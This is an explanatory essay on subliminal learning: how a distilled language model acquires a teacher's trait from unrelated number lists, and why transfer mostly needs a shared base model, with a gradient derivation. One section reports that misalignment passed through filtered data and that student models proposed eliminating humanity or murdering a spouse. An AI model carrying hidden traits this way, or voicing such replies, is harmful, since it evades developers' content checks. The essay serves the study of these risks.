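# Why subliminal trait transfer depends on a shared base model

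## How a model can pick up a trait from unrelated data

Subliminal learning occurs when one language model picks up a trait from another by training on output that has no evident connection to that trait. In the best-known example, researchers instruct a model to favour owls, have it write lists of numbers and train a second model on those lists. The second model then names the owl as its favourite animal far more often than it otherwise would. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported the effect in *Nature* in April 2026. They also found that it mainly occurs when both models are copies of the same model, which is odd because a list of numbers doesn't seem like something only one particular model could learn from.

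The experiments are a form of distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers often use distillation to make cheaper versions of large models, and they normally want the student to learn the teacher's skill at some task. A trait here means any measurable tendency of a model, such as naming one animal as its favourite. Subliminal transfer occurs when the student acquires one of the teacher's traits from training data that shows no evident sign of it.

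### Weights, loss and fine-tuning

A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word, a piece of a word or a number) that could come next in a text. These probabilities depend on the model's weights, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Even a modest model has billions of them. The network first computes a raw score, or logit, for each possible token, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with four candidate words, where logits of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 become probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. To write text, the model draws a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the calculation.

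Training changes the weights so that the predictions improve. The loss is a measure of how bad a prediction was: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the next word in the example is the one with probability 0.44, the loss is about 0.8, and if it is the one with probability 0.08, the loss is about 2.5. The gradient records, for every weight, how quickly the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. A gradient step then moves all the weights slightly the other way:

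new weights = old weights − (learning rate × gradient)

The learning rate is a small number that sets the size of the step. The gradient depends on both the training text and the model's current weights, so the same text can move the weights of two networks in quite different directions.

A model's initialization is the set of weights it has when a stage of training begins. Pretraining starts from random weights and trains the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, along the way. Fine-tuning continues training a pretrained model on a smaller, more specific dataset, so the initialization for this stage already encodes a great deal about language. When researchers write that two models "share an initialization", they may mean either the same random weights or the same pretrained weights.

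A system prompt is a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's message. Jurafsky and Martin point out that prompting does not change a model's weights, so a teacher whose preference for owls comes from a system prompt has the same weights as the model it came from.

### The number-list experiment, step by step

Li, Ying and colleagues (*Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, 2026) repeated the experiment in September 2026 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a freely downloadable model with about seven billion weights. Qwen was the base model, the trained model from which they made both the teacher and the student.

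The experiment began with a system prompt telling Qwen that it loved cats, thought about them all the time and should let this love influence its answers. In a quick check, the prompted model answered "cat" 50 times out of 50.

Next, the researchers had this teacher continue lists of numbers. A typical prompt gave it a few numbers, such as 545, 352 and 905, and asked for no more than ten others. The teacher produced 15,000 continuations. The researchers discarded any that contained something other than whole numbers from 0 to 999, or that ran past ten numbers, which left 14,853. For a trait like this one, a rule about format is enough to remove every explicit reference, because a list of integers cannot contain the word "cat".

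The student was a fresh copy of Qwen with no system prompt. Li and colleagues fine-tuned it for ten passes over up to 10,000 of the teacher's lists. They used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. The loss covered only the numbers the teacher had written, not the request, so each gradient step appeared only to make those numbers a little more probable.

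Finally, they asked the student ten variants of "what is your favourite animal?" and collected 200 answers to each. Qwen named the cat in 3.1% of its answers before any fine-tuning, while the student of the cat-loving teacher did so in 91.1%.

Ten passes over thousands of number lists might change a model's answers about animals no matter where the numbers came from. To check for this, Li and colleagues trained a control student in the same way, on lists that Qwen had produced without the cat prompt. The control student named the cat in 2.9% of its answers. The two students had the same starting weights and training procedure, so the gap between 2.9% and 91.1% has to come from the cat prompt's effect on the numbers.

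*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) counts a bias as transferred only if the student shows it more strongly than both the original model and a control. The control also provides the baseline to subtract from the student's rate when the ordinary rate is not close to zero. In the *Nature* study's owl experiment, for example, control students already named the teacher's favourite animal 12% of the time.

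The cat preference in Qwen is an unusually clean case. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) ran a similar procedure with ten animals. They confirmed the general effect in Qwen2.5-7B, but for the elephant, the dog and the tiger the student named the animal less often than its control did. In one of the larger effects, a Qwen student whose teacher favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, against 0.06% for the control. However, a shared base model does not guarantee transfer. Google's small Gemma3-4B showed a weaker effect than Qwen, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost none, although teacher and student shared a base model there too. Morgulis and Hewitt likewise found meaningful transfer from a prompted teacher in only one of the four models they tried.

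Fine-tuning can also make a student less likely to answer the question properly, as well as changing its favourite. In van der Weijden and colleagues' animal experiments, about 99% of replies from Qwen and its control student properly answered the question. For students of teachers with an animal preference, the share fell to about half, and many of the remaining replies expressed the preference in some other form.

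### What the *Nature* study reported

The team discovered subliminal trait transfer by accident, according to Anna Sztyber-Betley of the Warsaw University of Technology, a co-author of the study, in Science in Poland's *AI models can secretly pass preferences to other systems, researchers find*. They had been working on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow bad habit starts to behave badly in general. Their model had learned to write flawed code and had begun to act like an internet troll. When asked for random numbers, it kept producing 666 and 420. The researchers removed the numbers with unpleasant associations and fine-tuned a second model on the rest, and it showed signs of the same misalignment. They turned to milder traits, such as a fondness for owls, only after this result.

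The main experiments used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as both teacher and student. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), a press summary of the study, students named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time. The effect also appeared when the teacher wrote computer code instead of numbers. Van der Weijden and colleagues list written-out chains of reasoning as a third kind of data from the study.

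Misalignment, the trait that matters most for safety, also transferred through filtered data in which a developer checking for harmful content would have found only numbers. Live Science's *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* describes some of the answers. When asked what it would do as ruler of the world, one student model proposed ending suffering by eliminating humanity. The advice in the article's headline was a reply to a user who was fed up with her husband.

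Cloud and colleagues noted that favourite animals and trees are simple traits, and that it is not yet known how more complex ones might transfer. They gave a mathematical argument based on shared starting weights, but considered the mechanism in language models unclear. Sztyber-Betley, a co-author, called the effect weak and said that not every paragraph of machine-written text contains a hidden message.

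### Three meanings of "same model"

Press summaries give different conditions for transfer, which are easy to confuse. Nature Asia says the teacher and student must be the same model, for instance both GPT-4.1. Science in Poland says they must have the same underlying architecture. Live Science describes the student as a smaller model, which a second copy of GPT-4.1 is not.

An architecture specifies how many layers a network has, how wide they are and how they connect. Two models with the same architecture have weights in the same places, but the values of those weights can be entirely different. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) repeated pretraining nine times for each of five sizes of Pythia, an open model family made for research, using the same collection of text. Each run had a different random seed, which fixes both the starting weights and the way the text is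 shuffled into batches. The repeats mostly reached similar accuracy on standard tests, but they agreed only moderately on individual questions, at about 0.5 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

Two models can also have the same random starting weights. This is a stronger condition, since it requires the same architecture (a Pythia model with 160 million weights cannot start from the same numbers as one with 410 million). But if one model then sees the training text in a different order, its gradient steps differ and it ends up with different weights. Researchers can lose track of which models share starting weights. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) discovered that a set of released PolyPythia models, supposedly with different starting weights, had not used different seeds for them. They had to retrain two models to get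 a proper comparison.

The strictest condition is that teacher and student start from the same pretrained checkpoint, meaning one saved set of weights. "Same model" had this meaning in the GPT-4.1 experiments and in Li and colleagues' work with Qwen. The shared Qwen weights also included the developers' later training in following instructions. Sharing a pretraining run does not meet this condition. Each Pythia run, for example, has 154 saved checkpoints, and a teacher made from an early one and a student made from the last have the same architecture, random start and training text, but different weights.

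Models that share a checkpoint are therefore also the same in the other two ways. A pair such as GPT-4.1 and Qwen differs in all three ways and in pretraining text, so if transfer fails between them, the failure alone cannot show which difference was responsible.

The control student shows that the numbers carry the trait in some form, because the numbers were the only difference between the two students' training. The trait is hard to detect in them. When van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to tell a trait-bearing teacher's sequences from control sequences, it scored 0.53, where 0.5 is guessing. Sztyber-Betley has suggested that some of the trait may lie in obscure associations. For example, the owl-loving model often produced the number 121, and figure 121 in *Birds of America* is a snowy owl. But any model that had learned about the book could pick up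 that kind of association, whatever its architecture or starting weights, and the lists are the same whichever student trains on them. It is therefore not obvious why it should matter where the student's weights came from.

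## The finding that traits rarely cross between base models

In the *Nature* study, data from one base model changed students built on that model but mostly did not change other students. IBM's *AI models are picking up hidden habits from each other* reports that data from GPT-4.1 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 line, passed a trait to another copy of GPT-4.1 nano, but the effect disappeared when the researchers trained a version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 on the same data. According to Vice's *AI Is Talking Behind Our Backs About Glue-Eating and Killing Us All*, transfer also failed from Qwen to OpenAI's models.

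Accounts of the study also differ on how firm this boundary is. Nature Asia wrote that transfer "mainly" occurs within it, while IBM and Vice wrote "only". IBM and Science in Poland put the boundary at a shared architecture, but IBM adds that even closely related models from different checkpoints did not always pass on traits, which suggests that a shared architecture is not enough. Scientific American gives separately fine-tuned versions of one base model as an example of networks similar enough for the effect.

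A convincing test has to pair several teachers with several students. Suppose researchers make an owl-loving teacher from GPT-4.1 nano and another from Qwen, then train a student of each kind on each teacher's number lists. Teacher and student share a base model in two of the four pairs. If the researchers tried only a GPT teacher with a Qwen student and saw no transfer, the GPT lists might carry too little of the trait, or Qwen might be bad at learning traits this way. But if the GPT student learns from the GPT lists, those lists do carry the trait, and if the Qwen student learns from the Qwen lists, Qwen can learn traits this way. If the mixed pairs still fail, the reason must have something to do with how the two models are related.

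Checking the student in this way matters because some models hardly respond at all. In experiments by van der Weijden and colleagues, Ministral-8B barely learned even from a Ministral teacher, so a failure to learn from a Qwen teacher would be weak evidence about base models. They also point out that OpenAI no longer offers fine-tuning for the GPT-4.x models used in the original study. Researchers therefore can't rerun the GPT half of the comparison, and later tests use models that anyone can download.

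### Repeats with other models

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, tested transfer in both directions between Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo-3-7B, an open model of about the same size from the Allen Institute for AI. They trained students built on each model on number lists from teachers built on the other, whose favourite animals were cats, dogs or tigers. They collected 5,000 answers from each student to 50 questions about its favourite animal. The table shows the share of answers that named the teacher's favourite, with a matched Qwen pair in the first row for comparison.

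| Teacher | Student | Animal | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | cat | 2.0% | 67.7% |
| OLMo | Qwen | cat | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | dog | 10.1% | 5.2% |
| OLMo | Qwen | tiger | 8.4% | 2.6% |
| Qwen | OLMo | cat | 1.5% | 1.7% |
| Qwen | OLMo | dog | 11.9% | 13.2% |
| Qwen | OLMo | tiger | 11.3% | 6.2% |

In four of the six cases where the teacher and student had different base models, the student named the animal less often than before training. The largest rise was 1.3 percentage points, compared with 65.7 points for the matched pair. Blank and colleagues concluded that transfer between the two models does not occur. This is probably not because either model learns poorly, since they also found transfer within Qwen and, for some animals, within OLMo-3.

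Four other sizes of Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 14 billion weights, were also trained on the cat lists from the 7B teacher. They share the teacher's developer and product name, but each size has its own weights. The share of answers naming the cat changed by between −3.7 and +0.7 percentage points. So a shared product name is not enough for transfer. But the comparison can't show that the weights themselves make the difference, because models of different sizes also differ in architecture.

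A second repeat, *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), tested a skill instead of a preference. Three of its four authors also worked on the *Nature* study, so it is not a fully independent check. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to count how often a letter occurs in a string of words, which it learned to do with 97.6% accuracy. The teacher then answered 11,000 everyday instructions, and the researchers removed any that mentioned counting or spelling. After training on these answers, a student built on the same Qwen model improved from 27.3% to 44.1% at letter counting, while its control student scored 26.6%.

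Dubiński and colleagues then trained Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B, a model from Nvidia, on answers from a Qwen teacher. The Nemotron student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control and 9.8% for Nemotron before any training. Nemotron can learn the task, since training it directly on letter-counting examples raised its score to 80.9%. But learning from explicit examples is much easier than learning from unrelated text. Testing whether a Nemotron student can learn to count letters from a Nemotron teacher's everyday answers would be more informative.

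Nemotron also began with almost no skill at this task, while Qwen already had some ability for the training to strengthen. The correct answers ran from 0 to 10 in equal numbers, so a model that always gave the same answer would score 9.1%. Transfer is still possible from a low starting score. In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), letter counting passed between copies of Qwen2.5-7B, which scored only 10% before training.

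### From failed transfer to a model-specific signal

These failures are the main reason to think that the signal is specific to the model. If the number lists conveyed a love of owls through their meaning, as an essay in praise of owls would, any model that understood them should be able to learn it. Qwen should then learn it roughly as well from GPT-4.1 nano's lists as from a Qwen teacher's. Qwen learns little or nothing from GPT-4.1 nano's lists, so most of the effect must depend on something other than general meaning. According to IBM, the researchers call what passes between the models "model-specific statistical fingerprints".

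Blank and colleagues' filtering somewhat strengthens the argument. Besides checking the format, they used Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to look for numbers with any association with cats, such as 9 for a cat's nine lives or the character codes that spell "cat". A different model could plausibly have picked up on these associations, so the filter removed the part of the signal that was most likely to cross. Training on the remaining lists still made a Qwen student name the cat in about two thirds of its answers, but had almost no effect on an OLMo student. The filter also narrows the test, because a developer who checks only the format might leave in some associations that do cross.

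The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that any capable student would learn a general signal if there were one. A model can be good at most tasks and still respond poorly to this kind of training. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) presents SALVE, a method for recovering a teacher's system prompt from the data the teacher produced. SALVE approximately recovered the prompt even when training on the data had little effect on the student's behaviour, as happened with two Llama-3 students. The proposed explanation is that the trait was present in the data but ordinary fine-tuning failed to bring it out. The same could be true of a student with a different base model. If so, its failure to learn the trait would not show that the data contained no signal for it.

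The meaning of "specific to the model" is also unclear. Tang and colleagues note that the *Nature* study's negative results and mathematical argument together suggest that teacher and student may need to share an initialization. The negative results alone don't establish this, because pairs such as Qwen and OLMo differ in more than their starting weights. Blank and colleagues favour a different explanation, in which a trait corresponds to a direction in a model's internal activity (a steering vector) and these directions differ between models.

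### Why a null result can hide a small effect

A few failed pairs can rule out a large effect much more easily than a small one. In Blank and colleagues' tests, the OLMo student of the dog-loving Qwen teacher named the dog in 13.2% of its answers (95% confidence interval 12.3% to 14.2%), up from 11.9% before training. The 14-billion-weight Qwen student went from 1.4% to 2.1% for the cat (1.7% to 2.5%). Both intervals lie entirely above the scores from before training. They account for chance variation in the answers but not for variation between training runs, which can be large. Six runs of the matched Qwen pair averaged 67.7%, with an interval from 49.0% to 86.4%. The two small rises could therefore be real or accidents of a particular run.

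The choice of baseline adds to the uncertainty. Blank and colleagues compared these students with the same models before training, not with control students. After training, the Qwen student of the tiger-loving OLMo teacher named the tiger 2.6% of the time, down from 8.4%. Training on number lists probably lowered the rate for reasons unrelated to the teacher's preference. If lists from an OLMo teacher with no favourite animal had lowered it to 1%, then 2.6% would suggest weak transfer, but if they had lowered it to 4%, it would not. Only a control student could settle this. Dubiński and colleagues used a control student and found a gap of only 0.2 points. However, with 3,300 test questions, a score near 10% can vary by about a point either way through chance, so an effect that small would be hard to detect.

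Transfer also depends on the training recipe, and it can fail even when teacher and student are copies of the same model. Feng and colleagues trained Qwen students on the same 25,800 lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher. The student named the cat 3% of the time when they adjusted all of its weights, and 87% of the time when they used LoRA at rank 1, the setting that allows the smallest range of changes to the weights. The *Nature* study had found that a preference for kangaroos did not transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, and Blank and colleagues had found the same for rabbits and frogs. All three preferences transferred when Feng and colleagues used rank 1 and tuned the learning rate, although a preference for leopards still did not transfer reliably. In Blank and colleagues' own experiments, a preference for peacocks did not transfer after two passes over the data but did after ten.

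The way researchers question a student can also hide a change in its preferences. Blank and colleagues asked for one-word answers and counted how many exactly matched the animal's name. Feng and colleagues found that this method can miss most of the transfer. Many students reply "Qwen" when asked for a favourite animal in one word, but mention the teacher's favourite when they write a story or answer an everyday question. Feng and colleagues recommend measuring both kinds of response. A student whose base model differs from the teacher's might have a weak preference that appears only in longer answers.

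Researchers also sometimes describe a reduced effect as absent. In *Seed-Induced Uniqueness in Transformer Models*, Okatan, Akbaş and colleagues (2025) used very small language models of a single architecture. They taught a teacher to give short sentences two labels, one public and one hidden, and then trained students to copy only the public one. They then tested whether a simple classifier could predict the hidden label from a student's internal activity. The classifier was right about 74% of the time for a student that started with the teacher's weights, and 62% and 63% of the time for two students that started with different random weights. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Okatan and colleagues describe the two lower figures as a collapse to chance, but about half of the advantage over guessing remained.

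Neither figure measures transfer alone, though. The student with the teacher's weights started as a copy of the trained teacher, so it already contained whatever the teacher had learned, unlike the students in the number-list experiments. And because the hidden label was calculated from the words in the sentence, a classifier might recover some of it from any network that represents those words, even one that had learned nothing from the teacher.

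A larger experiment suggests that at least some of the null results were weak effects that went undetected. When Feng and colleagues trained a Llama student on a million lists from a cat-loving Qwen teacher, it went from never naming the cat in 1,000 answers to naming it in a few percent of them. A Qwen student trained on the same lists named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the LoRA settings. There was only one run per setting, but smaller experiments with two runs per student showed the same gap. Blank and colleagues normally used only 10,000 lists and could easily have missed an effect this weak. An explanation of the base model's role therefore has to account for why transfer between different models is so much weaker, but it does not have to rule it out.

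## The argument from shared starting weights

The *Nature* study bases its explanation of the base model's role on a theorem about a teacher and a student that start with identical weights. Suppose the teacher's weights then change a little, and the student takes one small gradient step towards reproducing the teacher's outputs. According to the theorem, the student's step can't go against the teacher's change, whatever inputs the student trains on. *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) expresses this as a non-negative inner product between the two changes. Equivalently, according to *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (Madl, 2026), the step either moves the student towards the teacher or is at right angles to the teacher's change.

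The inner product of two lists of numbers is the sum of the products of their matching entries. A model's weights form one very long list, and so does any change to them. Two changes with a positive inner product point in broadly the same direction, even if they move some weights in opposite directions. For example, (3, 1) and (2, −1) have an inner product of 6 − 1 = 5, although the second weight goes up in one and down in the other. An inner product of zero means the changes are at right angles, and a negative one means they point in broadly opposite directions.

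The theorem applies to any shared starting weights, whether random or pretrained. For a fine-tuned language model, the start is the pretrained checkpoint.

### The derivation

The proof is short if the loss is the squared error, here half the squared difference between the student's outputs and the teacher's. Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, and Brockers and colleagues both derive it this way. The student and teacher share starting weights θ₀, and the teacher's weights change by Δ to θ₀ + Δ.

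For a given input, let J be the table of output sensitivities at θ₀. It has a row for each output and a column for each weight, and each entry is the rate at which that output rises as that weight increases. (Mathematicians call this table the Jacobian.) If the teacher's change is small, multiplying it by the sensitivities gives the change in the teacher's outputs:

change in the teacher's outputs ≈ JΔ

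The student is still at θ₀, so its outputs are the same as the teacher's original ones. The gap between the two models' outputs therefore comes entirely from the teacher's change and also equals JΔ.

Gradient descent moves each weight in proportion to how much that weight would help to close the gap. To work this out, it multiplies the gap by the sensitivities again, this time with the rows and columns of the table exchanged (written Jᵀ). With a learning rate of η, the result is

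student's update ≈ η JᵀJΔ

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

Δ · (η JᵀJΔ) = η (JΔ) · (JΔ) = η |JΔ|²

The last expression is the squared length of JΔ multiplied by a positive number, so it can't be negative. The square appears because the same table is used twice, first to turn the teacher's change in weights into a change in outputs, and then to turn the gap in outputs back into a change in weights.

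The derivation holds for any input. A different input gives a different J, but the squared length of JΔ is never negative. When the student trains on many inputs at once, its update is an average of the updates for each input, so the inner product is an average of squared lengths. The student therefore doesn't need to train on questions about animals, or on anything else related to the teacher's trait. The inputs do affect the size of the inner product, which can be large for one dataset and almost zero for another.

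A similar direction in weight space would be of little interest if it had no effect on behaviour. The link to behaviour comes from the teacher's own loss, such as its loss on texts in praise of owls. Let g be the gradient of that loss at θ₀. If the teacher took a single gradient step with a learning rate of α, then Δ = −αg. When the student makes its own small update, the owl loss changes by approximately the inner product of g with that update, which is

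change in the teacher's loss ≈ −(η/α) |JΔ|²

So the loss falls or stays level to first order (ignoring effects that become negligible as the steps get smaller). After a step of training on number lists, the student is slightly better at predicting texts that praise owls. Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a kernel analysis, which tracks the student's predictions instead of its weights.

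The inner product is zero only if JΔ is zero on every training input, which means that the teacher's change has no first-order effect on the outputs the student copies. Brockers and colleagues argue that JΔ is almost never exactly zero on every input when the inputs are random noise, but it can come close with other data. Zhang and Chen trained small networks to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then made a teacher by training further with the labels for trousers and sandals swapped. The student also started from the original network, but it learned only to match the teacher's outputs for digits. In a convolutional network, a type designed for images, the student picked up almost none of the swap despite the shared starting weights. In a simpler network with four hidden units, the student made the swap about 41% as often as the teacher did, and this share fell in wider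 networks of the same kind.

### Probabilities and sampled tokens

Language models are usually trained on probabilities, and the theorem also holds in that case. Madl gives a version for softmax outputs, and so does *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (Chen, Ding and colleagues, 2026). Here J contains the sensitivities of the logits, so JΔ is the change in the teacher's logits. The variance of these changes across the vocabulary, weighted by each token's probability, replaces the squared length. This variance can't be negative either, and it is zero when the logits of all possible tokens shift by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

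In the number-list experiments, the student trains on the tokens the teacher wrote (hard labels) and has no access to the teacher's full probabilities (soft labels). A single sampled token can push the student the wrong way. But if the teacher gives a token a probability of 0.3, it writes that token about 30% of the time, so the average push over many samples is the same as the push from the full probabilities. Chen and colleagues derived how the remaining noise shrinks as the number of tokens grows. They also compared the two kinds of training in Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and with enough data the first steps pointed in almost the same direction. The theorem therefore holds on average for hard labels, and sampling noise is a minor problem for the first step if the dataset is large.

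### An example with two weights

A model with only two weights, a and b, can show both the theorem and its limits. The model's output is the product ab, which the student learns to copy, like the numbers in the owl experiment. The weight a alone represents the trait, such as how much the model likes owls. The teacher starts at (1, 1). Training it to raise a moves its weights to (1.1, 1), a change of (0.1, 0), and raises its output from 1 to 1.1.

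A student that also starts at (1, 1) has a product of 1, which is 0.1 too low. The product's sensitivity to a is b, and its sensitivity to b is a. Both are 1 here, so the student moves in the direction (1, 1). With a learning rate of 0.1, it goes to (1.01, 1.01). Its liking for owls has gone up, even though it was trained only on the product. Its distance from the teacher has also fallen from 0.1 to about 0.09.

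The student's second weight also rises, although the teacher's did not, because the product alone does not determine which weight changed. If the student trains until its product reaches 1.1, both weights end up at about 1.049. The student then matches the teacher's output exactly but has acquired only about half of the teacher's increase in a.

A student that starts at (1, −1) has a product of −1, which is 2.1 below the teacher's. A gap of 2.0 existed before the owl training, which added only 0.1. The student's sensitivities are −1 for a and 1 for b, so it moves along (−1, 1) to (0.79, −0.79). Its liking for owls has fallen, while the teacher's rose. The inner product of the student's step with the teacher's change is −0.021.

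This student still ends up closer to the teacher, at a distance of 1.82 instead of 2.00, because most of the original distance was in b, and b moves toward the teacher's value. A student can therefore get closer to the teacher's weights without following the change that gave the teacher its trait. In the theorem, the two happen together only because the models start from the same weights.

Much of the fall in a would happen without the owl training. A control student that starts at (1, −1) and learns from the original teacher at (1, 1) has a gap of 2.0 to close, and its a falls to 0.80. The owl training accounts only for the further drop from 0.80 to 0.79. The table shows the same comparison for two more starting points, again after one step with a learning rate of 0.1.

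| Student's start (a, b) | Gap in the product | Change in a | Change in a for the control student | Effect of the teacher's trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0.1 | +0.010 | 0 | +0.010 |
| (1, −1) | 2.1 | −0.210 | −0.200 | −0.010 |
| (−1, 1) | 2.1 | +0.210 | +0.200 | +0.010 |
| (2, 0.5) | 0.1 | +0.005 | 0 | +0.005 |

Three of these students start from different weights than the teacher. One moves away from the trait, but the other two acquire some of it, and the student at (−1, 1) acquires as much as the student that shares the teacher's starting weights.

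### Where the proof breaks without a shared start

The same two problems arise in a network of any size. Suppose the student starts from other weights, where its table of sensitivities is K, and let s be the gap between the two models' outputs before the teacher's training. The student's update becomes

student's update ≈ η Kᵀ(s + JΔ)

and its inner product with the teacher's change is

η (KΔ) · s + η (KΔ) · (JΔ)

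The first term comes from the starting gap and would exist even if the teacher had no trait. Two separately trained language models differ in many of their next-token predictions, so s is likely to be much larger than the effect of a preference for owls. In that case, most of the student's training moves it toward the teacher's general behavior. A control student trained on data from an ordinary teacher has the same starting gap, so subtracting its result removes this term, at least for the first step.

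The second term carries the trait. If the teacher and student start from the same weights, K and J are the same table and the term is a square, so it cannot be negative. If they start from different weights, the term is a product of two different quantities and can be positive, negative or zero. In the two-weight example its sign depends on b, which is why the student at (1, −1) moved the wrong way. Madl calculated the corresponding product for small image classifiers whose teacher and student had different random weights. It was zero or negative in every direction tested, and the students did no better than chance.

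If the two models have different architectures, the inner product is undefined. The teacher's change is a list of changes to particular weights, and a student with a different number or arrangement of weights has no matching list. The student's update could still lower the student's loss on texts about owls, but the theorem doesn't establish whether it does.

Transfer between different models should be close to zero if their sensitivities have nothing in common, because the positive and negative contributions from a vast number of weights and tokens would mostly cancel out. This may partly explain why transfer from Qwen to OLMo is so weak. But the theorem doesn't show that the sensitivities are unrelated. Language models learn from similar text and end up with similar abilities, so some of their sensitivities might be related even when their weights are not.

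### From "sufficient" to "required"

The theorem proves that a shared start is enough to ensure that a small step does not oppose the teacher's change. The proof does not address whether transfer requires a shared start. In a very simple model, the students at (−1, 1) and (2, 0.5) are counterexamples to the claim that it does.

A more general counterexample comes from reordering a network's hidden units, which are the units between the input and the output. If two units in the same layer swap positions and each keeps its incoming and outgoing weights, the list of weights changes but the network computes exactly the same function.

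Suppose a network has one input and two hidden units. The first unit has an incoming weight of 3 and an outgoing weight of 1, and the second has 2 and −5. For an input of 1, the output is 3 × 1 + 2 × (−5) = −7. Swapping the two units changes the list of weights from (3, 1, 2, −5) to (2, −5, 3, 1). Every position in the list now has a different value, but the output is still −7.

Suppose a teacher starts from the original network and raises its first weight from 3 to 3.1, which raises its output to −6.9. A student with the teacher's original weights makes an update in the direction (1, 3, −5, 2), which has a positive inner product with the teacher's change. A student with the reordered weights makes an update in the direction (−5, 2, 1, 3), whose inner product with that change is negative, so by the theorem's measure this student moves in the wrong direction.

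But the second student's update is the first student's update in the new order. Each hidden unit gets the same adjustment as its counterpart in the other student, so the two students still compute the same function after this step and every later one. If the hidden units of a language model were reordered this way, the two students would name the owl equally often after training. Transfer would be as strong as with a shared start, even though the teacher and the reordered student started with different weights.

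Pretraining a model twice will almost certainly not produce a reordered copy, so this example doesn't predict that Qwen can teach OLMo. One could also keep the requirement by restating it as the same weights "up to reordering". But the example does show that having the same numbers in the same places doesn't matter in itself. The reordered student shares the teacher's starting function and way of responding to training, and two models could perhaps share some of this without being copies.

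Li and colleagues call shared initialization a "strict prerequisite" for transfer, partly because a student with a different initialization stayed near chance in their image-classifier experiment. That experiment tested only one kind of network, and their mathematical argument can't make the claim general because it assumes a shared initialization. Without that assumption, the argument no longer guarantees alignment, but it doesn't prove that transfer will fail.

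Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, also conclude that a shared initialization is required, but for a different reason. They suggest treating the teacher as almost a random network when it writes numbers. A prompt about owls would then shift the numbers through accidental connections in the weights, with no meaningful link between owls and any number. The student would need the same accidental connections to get from the numbers back to owls, and separate training runs are unlikely to produce them.

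Hadley and Gultepe tested the idea by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. If transfer relied on meaningful connections, the noise should have disrupted it. Instead, the shift in animal preferences became 1.9 times as large in a small Gemma model and 1.3 times as large in Llama 3.1 8B. This is good evidence that accidental connections can carry a trait. It is weaker evidence that transfer requires a shared base model, because the teacher and student always started from the same weights in these experiments. The argument also assumes, as Hadley and Gultepe state, that the relevant connections don't arise naturally when models learn from similar data. If some of them do, a trait could partly transfer between different base models.

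Tang and colleagues, however, found some transfer between models with different starting weights, so shared starting weights are not strictly required. Sharing them could still make transfer much stronger, which would fit the experiments with Qwen, OLMo and Llama.

### Direction and amount

As Madl points out, the theorem settles whether transfer can happen, "but not how much" of a trait the student will acquire. An inner product just above zero satisfies the theorem as well as a large one does. The theorem is therefore consistent with the result that Ministral-8B barely learned from a Ministral teacher.

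Chen and colleagues explain one reason why the student's first step can point in a very different direction from the teacher's change, Δ. The step points along JᵀJΔ (or the softmax version of it), and the matrix magnifies the parts of Δ that strongly affect the training outputs and shrinks the parts that hardly affect them. Suppose Δ is (0.1, 1), and the matrix multiplies the first entry by 100 and the second by 1 because the training outputs respond much more strongly to the first. The student then moves along (10, 1), almost entirely in the direction in which the teacher changed least. The inner product of the two vectors is 2, which is positive as the theorem requires, but their cosine similarity is only about 0.2, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

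Chen and colleagues found that, in Qwen and Gemma, the first training step aligned poorly with the teacher's change and expressed the trait only weakly. Correcting for the distortion with an estimate of the matrix improved the alignment for all five traits they tested. More training also undid much of the distortion, especially with soft labels.

### How far real training is from the theorem

The theorem describes idealised training, in which the teacher and the student each take one small step of plain gradient descent. The argument about the teacher's loss holds only under all of these conditions. The argument about direction still holds if the teacher takes many steps, as long as its total change stays small.

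The theorem's conclusion can fail if the teacher changes too much, even when the student shares its starting weights. In the two-weight example, a teacher that moves from (1, 1) to (−2, −2) ends with a product of 4. A student at (1, 1) has to raise its own product to match, and it does so by increasing both weights. This is directly opposite to the teacher's change, which decreased both, because the sensitivities at the starting point no longer describe how the teacher got from one output to the other.

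Fine-tuning may avoid such extremes, since it usually changes a pretrained model far less than pretraining did. Madl measured how well the approximation held in a small image classifier by comparing the student's actual first step with the predicted one. The alignment between them was 0.98 for teachers whose weights had changed only a little and fell to 0.87 as the changes grew. Zhang and Chen found that a larger change in the teacher helped the student at first, because it gave a clearer signal, but that the student's performance dropped once the change became too large.

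If the teacher takes many steps, its total change is a sum of gradients taken at different points, which need not be parallel to the gradient of the teacher's loss at θ₀. A student's first step could then have a positive inner product with the teacher's change and still slightly raise the teacher's loss.

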